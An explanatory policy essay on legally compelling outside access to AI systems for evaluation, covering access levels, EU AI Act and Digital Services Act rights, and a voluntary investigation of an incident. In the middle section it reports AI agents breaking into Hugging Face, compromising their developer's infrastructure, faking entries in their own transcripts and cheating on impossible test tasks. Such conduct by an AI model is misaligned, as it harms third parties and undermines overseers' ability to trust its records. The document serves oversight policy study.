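# Compelling Repeated Outside Access to AI Systems for Evaluation: Penalties, Continuing Remedies and the Quality of the Evaluation

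## What outside evaluation of an AI system involves

Outside evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is the testing of an AI product, or of the trained network inside it, by people independent of the company that made it. They may check whether the product treats one group of people worse than another, whether it would help somebody plan a cyberattack, or whether the company's claims about its safety are accurate. Outsiders can seldom find this out without the company's help, because the company usually runs the network on its own servers, keeps the training records and sets the terms of use. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that, as a result, the leading developers largely decide what evaluators examine, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns.

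Lawmakers have begun to take some of that control away. The European Union can now demand that a company open certain models to testers. Since April 2026, four American states have enacted laws about outside evaluators, although California's does not require any company to undergo an evaluation.

### The model and the system

A person typing into ChatGPT is using a system, and the model is one part of it. The *model* is the trained network, which consists of a very large set of numbers adjusted by training (the parameters, or weights) and the architecture that determines how to compute with them. The *system* is the product, made up of one or more models, an interface that takes requests and returns answers, and whatever connects and surrounds these. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) proposed this division in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* after reviewing more than 80 regulatory, standards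 and policy documents, in which they found the boundary often ambiguous.

Under their test, a doubtful component belongs to the model if the product needs it to work out an answer, training changes it, and it normally stays fixed after release. The weights meet all three conditions. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the company places ahead of the user's words, does not, because it is text, not trained parameters. A database in which the product looks up documents does not meet them either, so both belong to the system.

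Whether a fault lies in the model or in the system built around it can decide who is responsible. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues discuss, the court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed components of the system, not the underlying model, for eliciting that material. Changes to a system may also leave a problem in the model. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. It let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures to the product, but the model may still have contained personal data.

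Testers also have to choose between the bare model and the finished product, and either choice misses something. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), results for a bare model are a poor guide to a product that has its own instructions, tools and means of acting. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that tests of the finished product can underrate the model, because the company's safeguards may block a dangerous answer that the model itself could give. The use matters too. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a single model that screens job applicants in one product and drafts emails in another, where perhaps only the screening calls for an independent evaluation.

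### From a question to a finding

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses *evaluation* to mean hands-on testing that establishes how safe a model or system is, what it can do and what risks it carries. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to provoke bad behaviour. In benchmarking, they give the model a fixed set of problems and score its answers. Any evaluation needs a question, a test that addresses it, a measure and a finding.

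A fairness test shows the parts plainly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated one in which the question was how far apart a model's average predictions lie for two groups of people. The evaluator feeds the model a batch of cases from both groups and records its predictions; Goyal and colleagues allowed between 4 and 100 such queries for each estimate. The measure is the absolute difference between the two averages:

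gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Suppose that a model scoring loan applications from 0 to 1 gives men an average of 0.62 and women an average of 0.47. The finding is that this version of the model scores women 0.15 lower on average, on applications like those tested. This is an estimate from a limited batch. If a much larger batch would have shown a gap of 0.10, the estimate was off by 0.05. Goyal and colleagues graded their simulated auditors by the average size of this error.

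An evaluation of whether a model has a dangerous ability can miss a danger that exists (a *false negative*) or overstate one (a *false positive*). False negatives are the harder problem for anyone relying on the result, because from outside they look the same as a correct finding that the danger is absent. A finding is therefore of little use unless the evaluator states its limits. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record the version they tested, its purpose and users, the data and tools connected to it, and everything they left out, and that no one automatically apply a result from one workplace or population to another.

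Many authors use *audit* for what others call evaluation. In law, an audit is usually a check on whether a company has met stated obligations, and an auditor can do much of this by reviewing documents, without querying the model.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

These terms describe how much of a model's workings a tester can see. For example, a shop's chat assistant might answer "No" when a customer asks to return a coat, and a tester might want to know whether that reply is a lie, a question Goyal and colleagues also used.

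With *black-box access* the tester can send requests and read the replies, and sometimes also the reasoning the model writes before answering. Here the tester would read the "No", rephrase the request and look for contradictions. *Grey-box access* adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. The tester might learn that "No" had a probability of 0.52 and "Yes" 0.46, so the model was almost as likely to answer "Yes". With *white-box access* the tester can examine the whole network. The tester can read the activations, which are the numbers passed between the network's layers as it forms the reply, compare them with those that appear when the model answers truthfully, and alter them to see whether the answer changes.

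The borders between the levels are conventions. Charnock and colleagues count viewing some activations as grey-box access and reserve "white-box" for full access, including the ability to change the model's internal states. Goyal and colleagues instead treat access as a continuous scale that runs from the reply text inward, layer by layer. Black-box access also varies. A company may let testers query only the public product, or it may give them a version with the safety filters off or one that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers will learn much more about what the model can do from either of these versions than from the public product.

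Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They work through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Experiments have begun to show that deeper access helps with some questions more than others. Deeper access also worries companies more, because a skilled tester can work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities alone.

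### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The *AI Act* is the European Union's general law on AI. Its rules for models cover *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many different tasks and go into many different products. Providers of the most advanced ones have extra duties because these models may pose *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harm such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the Union's executive), supervises general-purpose models and has been able to enforce the rules for them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, while national authorities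 deal with most others. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that the office can request information from providers of the most advanced models, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office prefers to begin with technical talks. It took its first formal step in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests covered independent outside evaluation, among other subjects, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

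The *Digital Services Act* (DSA), which is older than the AI Act, covers online intermediaries such as marketplaces, social networks and app stores. Its heaviest duties fall on very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, and the European Commission is their main regulator. These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, undergo independent audits and give certain researchers access to data. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the added duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function,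 which has 159.1 million users. OpenAI is therefore responsible under the AI Act for its model and the system built on it, and under the DSA for its search service's effects on users.

### Who the outside evaluators are

*FLARE-AI* (2026) includes a common scale for classifying evaluators, from the company's own staff, through contractors, to independent third parties. An evaluator sent by a public authority has no obvious place on it. For questions of access, it is more useful to know who chose the evaluator, because that largely determines what the evaluator still needs from the company.

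A regulator may appoint an expert. Under the AI Act, the Commission can draw on a standing list or on its Scientific Panel, a body of 60 specialists whose appointment was announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to check experts' independence by looking at shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and at any contracts between the expert and an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission must weigh such contracts, but they do not automatically bar an expert. The company may file reasoned objections to the expert but does not make the choice. The expert needs the company to provide a working connection that is fast enough for the tests and has no obstacles built into it.

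An auditor hired by the company needs far more, because the company chooses and pays the auditor, signs the contract and supplies the evidence. The DSA uses this arrangement. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the rule that very large platforms undergo an audit at least once a year "at their own expense". Further EU rules, available in the EUR-Lex legal database, require the audited company to secure the auditor's independence through clauses in the contract. The makers of general-purpose models also engage outside evaluators under a code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, and the AI Office is working out how independent and how qualified these evaluators must be. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) separates that work from the requirements for experts whom the Commission appoints. In September 2026, Anthropic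 and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded" evaluators to their laboratories with privileges like those of employees. These evaluators resemble hired auditors, whoever pays them, because the company decides whether to admit them.

Other researchers, including academics, journalists, security specialists and civil society groups, choose their own questions and don't need to be commissioned. *FLARE-AI* credits them with wider coverage and a quicker response to new problems than staff or contractors can offer. However, they use the model through accounts that the company can close, on terms that the company wrote. Adan and colleagues note that people who probe models this way risk losing access or receiving legal threats. The DSA gives some researchers a firmer basis for getting data. Under the conditions reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a "vetted researcher" must, among other things,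 be affiliated with a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A regulator then requests the data on the researcher's behalf. For data that is already public, however, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, directs applicants to the platform itself in its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

An evaluator needs more than a free choice of questions to be independent. Adan and colleagues require that evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, have the means to run and repeat the tests, and can keep evaluating over time. In their study of twelve evaluation projects in Africa, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never reached more than partial independence. Kenya's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had a similar experience in a joint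 international exercise in 2025. Its staff wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, and the published report credits them as co-authors, but there is no record that they ran a model themselves.

Appointed experts, hired auditors and self-directed researchers all need something the company holds before they can begin. Anyone who wants to secure their work by law therefore has to work out how to make an unwilling company grant access, how to maintain that access after the first evaluation, when the model has changed and public attention has moved on, and what an evaluator can learn from it.

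## Voluntary access and the argument for compelling it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, for instance by running commands on a computer. OpenAI then chose to let three outside researchers into its offices to find out what the agents had done, and it set many of the terms. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third worked for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Goyal and colleagues say that this was the only outside investigation of the break-in, and that the incident did not trigger California's reporting duty for AI developers. That duty covers only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

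### The terms of METR's investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe those terms in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July, although the original plan allowed two. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, after they raised doubts about the data.

The extra days changed the findings. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning, and part of the message board on which the agents had coordinated. At their request, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the whole board, but the board arrived late on the last day of the first visit. On the second visit, they searched their transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack and found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on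 a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. For the third visit, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had, and coverage rose to a little over 90%. The researchers learned only then that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts, and they found such entries in about 7% of the set.

OpenAI also fixed the period under study, from 26 June to 13 July. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the scope as the week of the attack. The agreed period was longer, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The period excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which went back to May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

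Within that period the researchers could answer seven questions. Six closely follow questions from METR's earlier guide to such investigations, such as what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. This was a fair question, and the test had contributed. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs in it cannot be broken into by the permitted route, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some questions on METR's earlier list were left out, though their answers would have told the public more about OpenAI. They asked whether an incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation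 could take weeks or months, but says a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner.

The researchers could not query the main model, an unreleased one that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Neither the outside researchers nor OpenAI's staff could therefore test how the model would act under other conditions.

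Finally, OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how the main model had been trained. The researchers kept the right to state at the top of the report whether anything important was missing without explanation, and they wrote that nothing was.

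METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with the company. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues add that METR's work depends on strong relationships with developers, and that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that these considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

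### Who can refuse

Access is *voluntary* if the company may refuse it without facing a legal sanction, and *compelled* if refusal exposes the company to one. The distinction does not depend on how friendly the two sides are, since a company may gladly hand over everything under a legal order or haggle over every file in an investigation it asked for.

Access can be compelled in some respects and voluntary in others. The Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit but lets the platform choose the auditor. At OpenAI every term was voluntary, including whether an investigation took place.

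### The agreements with CAISI

The United States government relies on voluntary access too. Its main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated theirs, and every major American developer now takes part.

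The agreements have produced a good deal of testing. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models. CAISI can test models before and after release and work in classified settings. Developers "frequently" give it versions of their models with weakened or absent safeguards.

A company can still decide whether to submit a particular model, when to submit it, and whether to supply the version without safeguards. NIST mentions no penalty for withholding a model and no commitment to publish results. It describes any changes that follow a test as "voluntary product improvements".

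An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 kept to this approach. It set up a process for willing companies to share their most advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, objected that the order lets companies decide whether to release their models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

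Outsiders cannot check how the arrangement works because the government has kept its details secret. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

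### The argument for compulsion

The case for using the law instead runs as follows:

1. A company under evaluation should not choose its evaluator, the questions or what the evaluator publishes.
2. Under voluntary access, the company can choose all of these.
3. A sanction for refusal takes that choice away.

Therefore, the law should compel access.

Premise 1 is based on a conflict of interest. A company that expects a bad result to drive away customers or bring in a regulator has a reason to pick a lenient evaluator and steer the questions away from its weak points. But the premise is too strong as worded, because the company also knows things that improve an evaluation. OpenAI's staff explained to METR how they had assembled the data, and their comments on the drafts led to corrections. European lawmakers do not fully accept the premise either, since they let platforms hire their own auditors.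 It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the company may advise on the evaluator, the questions and the publication, but should not have the final say when other people will rely on the result. If the company wants a test only for its own use, there is no harm in letting it choose everything.

The OpenAI case supports premise 2 well. The company chose whom to invite, set the dates and could redact the report. The researchers had some influence, since they secured the right to publish the scope and terms, and OpenAI shared more data after they documented how much was missing. But that influence depended on OpenAI wanting a report that people would believe, and a company with more to hide might not want one. METR adds in a footnote that the prospect of future invitations could affect how the researchers wrote even if OpenAI threatened nobody.

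Premise 3 is the weakest, because a sanction takes a choice away from the company only if the law gives that choice to somebody else. If a law requires an evaluation but lets the company hire the evaluator, the company still decides who evaluates it. The sanction must also cost the company more than it gains by refusing, or the company can refuse and pay.

Incomplete compliance is harder to punish than refusal. OpenAI assembled the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, a sensible method, but the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity. A company ordered to produce the relevant transcripts could have handed over the same set and believed it had complied. The researchers found the gap because they knew how to look for it and had a second visit to do so.

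Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires that compelled access do more good than harm compared with the voluntary access it would replace. Most objections to compulsion are aimed at this fourth premise.

### Leaks

Companies fear that evaluators will expose their secrets. Black-box access can already reveal a model's design, and Goyal and colleagues point out that it also allows outsiders to extract training data and to train a rival on the model's answers. An evaluator with the weights could leak far more, and one who worked for several developers would be an attractive target for thieves. This objection counts against premise 4, because a leaked model might do more harm than an evaluation prevents. It also bears on premise 1, because a company with real secrets needs some say over publication.

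METR's investigation goes a long way towards answering the worry about leaks. The researchers read about 1,300 unredacted transcripts on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI checked the text before publication. A law could require the same precautions, so the danger of leaks is more a reason to regulate how evaluators work than to let companies refuse them. Redaction is the difficult part, because a company that can remove trade secrets can also remove embarrassing facts. METR's report opens with a statement of whether the evaluator thinks something important was removed, which is an easy but partial safeguard. Letting a neutral party settle disputes about what counts as a secret would be a stronger one.

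### Loss of candour

A company under legal threat may answer only what the law requires, through its lawyers. OpenAI did much more for METR. It made nine researchers available for detailed conversations and raised the limit on how much text the team could process with its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. It also switched off filters that had stopped its model from analysing material about hacking, which Wijk and colleagues call crucial to their work. An order could hardly have listed all of this in advance. If compulsion made companies less forthcoming, evaluators might gain access to more companies but learn less from each, which would undermine premise 4. The objection also weakens premise 3, because refusal is much easier to punish than unhelpfulness.

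There are two replies. First, voluntary access can make evaluators less candid too. The METR researchers made some of their editorial judgements with future invitations in mind, and an evaluator whose access did not depend on the company's goodwill would have less reason to do so. Second, a regulator can hold compulsion in reserve, as the AI Office does when it starts with technical talks. A company that wants to avoid a formal order then has a reason to be helpful.

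Under the present arrangement, companies also decide which incidents to disclose. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because reporting such incidents is still voluntary.

### Capture by the state

A government that can compel access to an AI company's systems may use the power for its own purposes. It could send evaluators who look for military uses, hide results that embarrass it, or harass a company it dislikes. This objection to premise 3 holds that a sanction moves control over the evaluator, the questions and publication from the company to the government, which may have conflicts of interest of its own.

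The American record gives this some weight. NIST says CAISI's agreements reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, so politicians already influence what the centre tests. CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and one of its directors lasted four days, according to Tom's Hardware. The government has also refused to make its testing framework public.

But all of this happened under voluntary access, so keeping access voluntary does not keep politics out. Voluntary access may even make secrecy easier, because the two parties can agree to tell nobody what they have done. A statute can name the evaluating body, protect its staff from dismissal, require it to publish and allow the company to appeal to a court. Those protections depend on the courts and legislature behind them. In a country where the government controls both, the objection still holds,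 and compulsion could be worse than voluntary access.

### Too few evaluators

A right of access is of little use without people who can evaluate the systems. Three researchers had to analyze transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens each, so they gave most of the work to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called its analysis "very credulous". The researchers did not catch the model lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. Ryan Greenblatt, the researcher from Redwood, worries that future investigations will be even harder, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The objection to premise 4 is that, if competent evaluators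 are scarce, compelling every company to admit them would add paperwork but little useful evaluation.

Part of this shortage came from the terms of access. Wijk and colleagues write that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that such work was "completely infeasible" in the time they had. A legal right to stay for two months would have reduced the problem without more experts. The rest is a real shortage of evaluators, which sanctions against AI companies won't fix. It is a reason to pay for more evaluators, and to use compulsion first on the few companies whose models could do the most damage.

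### A company that cooperates and then refuses

A company that voluntarily gives evaluators access to one model can withhold the next. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, access to its Claude Mythos 5 model. In September it launched Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute for testing, although it gave access to similar American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The company gave ITPro no explanation.

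Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute. Neither company had confirmed this. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The year of cooperation does not count against premise 2. Anthropic could have refused in April but chose not to, and the institute had no more right to the model then than in September. A record of cooperation is some evidence of what a company will do next, but it is least reliable when it matters most, because a company worried about a new model has more reason to keep testers away from it.

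A refusal can itself warn customers and governments, but only if they hear about it and can rule out innocent reasons for it. Here the news came through the press, and there were several possible reasons. The United States had restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June. The White House may have asked the company to hold back. The institute had also recently published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, though nobody has shown that this influenced the decision. Anthropic did not have to say whether any of these was the reason.

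A British law with a sanction for refusal would have imposed little on Anthropic in April, when it was willing to cooperate anyway, but would have mattered in September. The best argument for compulsion is that it matters most when a company is no longer willing to cooperate. It is less clear that the law would have secured access. If the White House did ask for the models to be withheld, Anthropic would have had to disobey one government or the other, and the American one has more power over it. Britain might have collected a fine without getting access to the models. An American law, meanwhile, could have guaranteed access for CAISI without helping the British institute. Whether compulsion works on a company that sells its models worldwide therefore depends on which government holds the right of access and what it can do if the company refuses.

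## The legal right of access and who holds it

A right of access is a legal power to make somebody open something to inspection. The *holder* can demand access, the *duty-bearer* must give it, the *object* is what the duty-bearer must open, and the *purpose* is what the holder may demand access for. METR's visit to OpenAI had an object (the transcripts) and a purpose (the seven questions), but METR had no right to demand access and OpenAI had no duty to give it.

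Each part gives an unwilling company something to dispute. It can reply that the person asking is not the holder, that another company is responsible, that the law covers documents but not the item requested, or that the regulator wants it for a purpose the law does not recognise. The main European rights differ in all four parts:

| Provision | Holder | Duty-bearer | Object | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
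| AI Act, Article 91 | European Commission | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Documents and information | Checking compliance |
| AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission, which may appoint experts | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | The model, including source code | Checking compliance or investigating systemic risk |
| AI Act, Articles 74 and 75a | AI Office, for the systems it supervises | Mainly the system's provider | The system, its documents and data, and sometimes its source code | Checking compliance |
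| DSA, Article 37 | Auditor hired by the platform | Very large platform or search engine | Relevant data and premises | Yearly check on DSA duties |
| DSA, Article 40 | Regulators and, through them, vetted researchers | Very large platform or search engine | Platform data | Supervision, or research on systemic risks |

### Access to models

Article 91 of the AI Act gives the Commission a right to information. Acting through the AI Office, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation the Act obliges it to keep, along with any other information needed to check compliance. The AI Office might learn how a company tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks and what it found, but it would still be relying on the company's own tests.

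The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office run its own evaluation for either of two purposes. The Office may check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks from the most advanced models, particularly after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. This second purpose does not require a request for information to have failed first. In either case the Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, but it does not need the Board's consent.

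The Commission can request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code, the programs that engineers wrote to train and run the model. Article 92 does not mention the weights, which come from training and are not written by engineers, so a regulator who wanted them would probably have to argue that they fall under "further appropriate technical means". The Commission's implementing regulation covers those means in more detail and entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

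A request for access must give its legal basis, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusal. Neither article lets officials enter a company's offices.

### Access to systems

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation 2026/1744, amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines, and of AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model.

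The AI Office has sole authority over ChatGPT because OpenAI developed both the product and the model. If a start-up builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, a national authority supervises the tool. National authorities also supervise some systems where one company made both the system and the model. These include systems related to regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure, some systems that police forces, border agencies and banks provide, and systems for use in the administration of justice. The AI Office's sole authority does not cover most customers, so an employer that uses ChatGPT to sort job applications answers to its national authority.

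Under this division, a national authority might examine the recruitment tool and find that a fault comes from OpenAI's model, which only the AI Office supervises. Article 75 therefore allows the authority to ask the AI Office for help, and the AI Office must pass on the information it considers relevant within 30 days. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

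Article 74 gives the supervisor strong rights over *high-risk* systems, which include those for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit and education. The supervisor is entitled to the documentation and to the datasets that the provider used for training and testing. Source code is harder to obtain. The supervisor must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
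2. It has exhausted the tests and audits that it could base on the provider's documents and data, or these have proved insufficient.

Suppose the recruitment tool scores women lower than men. The authority can measure the gap without seeing the code, by submitting applications from both groups. If the documents and data do not explain the gap, and the explanation matters to whether the tool meets the requirements, the authority has a good case for seeing the code. For now it would struggle to meet the first condition, because the requirements do not apply to uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027, or to systems in regulated products until 2 August 2028.

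The AI Office has additional powers over the systems it supervises alone. Under Article 75a, it can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works, and preserve data and documents the Office may need. The article does not limit these orders to high-risk systems. The AI Office can also appoint outside experts and auditors, and it has the ordinary powers of a product-safety authority, including the power to acquire samples under a cover identity. This might let it test a chatbot as a paying customer without warning the company.

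Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but only in the Union. This is a serious limit because the leading American developers do much of their work in the United States.

The AI Office has two ways to use its powers to obtain information, datasets and source code. It can send a *simple request*, which a company may decline to answer, although any answer must be correct and not misleading. It can also adopt a binding *decision*, which the company can challenge before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Access under a simple request is therefore voluntary, even though the request comes from a regulator.

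The law does not make clear whether the power to order "access" to a system includes its source code. Article 75a lists that power in addition to the others and attaches neither of Article 74's two conditions to it. But those conditions would mean little if the AI Office could avoid them by relying on a different paragraph, so a company would have a reasonable argument for refusing. Article 92 contains no such conditions for the code of a general-purpose model, so on the face of the law, a recruitment tool's code has more protection than that of the most powerful models.

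### What outsiders can do under the AI Act

All of these rights belong to public authorities. The experts in an Article 92 evaluation work on the Commission's behalf, and an independent researcher cannot use the article to demand anything from a developer. If a university team suspects that a model would help somebody plan a cyberattack, it can test the public product, ask the company for more access or try to interest the regulator.

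The AI Act gives several ways to do the last of these. Anyone can complain to a supervisory authority about a suspected breach, and Article 75a lets the AI Office act on a complaint about a system it supervises before opening a formal investigation. Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain about the model's provider, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. A well-supported complaint could lead the AI Office to demand information, according to Mondaq. The complainant has no right to see that information.

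Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, come closer to having their own right of access. Under the amended Article 77, they can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the system, which must request it from the company if necessary. If the documentation does not show whether a high-risk system has broken the law on fundamental rights, the public body can ask the supervisor to organise a test and must be closely involved in it.

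It is reasonable to restrict these rights to authorities, because a right to source code is dangerous in careless hands and a court can review what a regulator does with it. But nobody else can act if the regulator does not. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office as significantly under-resourced for its task. It cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no figure, and it has given the office more systems to supervise.

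### Auditors and researchers under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives rights to people outside government. Article 37 requires a very large platform to cooperate with the auditor it has hired, give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the DSA, such as assessing the risks of its service. This may need tests of an algorithm, but the DSA does not require the auditor to judge whether the underlying AI model is safe in general.

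Article 40 gives regulators a right to data and to explanations of how a platform's algorithms work. A national regulator requests data on behalf of vetted researchers, whose research must contribute to understanding systemic risks in the Union or to assessing the platform's measures against them. The platform then has 15 days to ask for the request to be changed if it does not have the data, or if disclosure would create serious security problems or expose trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

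The designation of ChatGPT extends these rights to the chatbot's search function from January 2027. The first platforms the Commission designated, in 2023, had a year from the start of their duties to complete an audit. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first audit would be due around January 2028. Researchers might ask for data on which websites ChatGPT's search recommends to people with questions about an election. They could not use Article 40 to demand a version of the model without safeguards, because the article only gives access to data.

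A chatbot can also come under the DSA by being part of a designated platform. The Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok chatbot in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

For AI systems in designated services, the European Parliament and Council call the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry", although the AI Office can still investigate under the AI Act. An auditor chosen by OpenAI may therefore be the first outsider to check ChatGPT's search function. Under the Omnibus, regulators may also use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Platforms must publish their DSA audit reports, but they may remove confidential details, which could include those the AI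 Office needs.

### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Act allows the AI Office to increase the pressure on a model's provider in stages:

1. *Talks.* The AI Office discusses its concerns with the company, which may hand over documents voluntarily.
2. *A request for information* under Article 91.
3. *A request for access* under Article 92, followed by an evaluation.
4. *A request for measures* under Article 93, such as new safeguards or the withdrawal of the model from the European market.

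The AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the company before making any of the three formal requests. Before requesting access, for example, it can use the dialogue to ask about the company's internal tests and safeguards. The Office does not have to go through every stage, since an investigation of systemic risk can begin with a request for access.

The Hugging Face attack and similar incidents at Anthropic gave the AI Office a reason to start using its powers, which took effect on 2 August 2026. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public, and that the Commission would decide later whether to follow up formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

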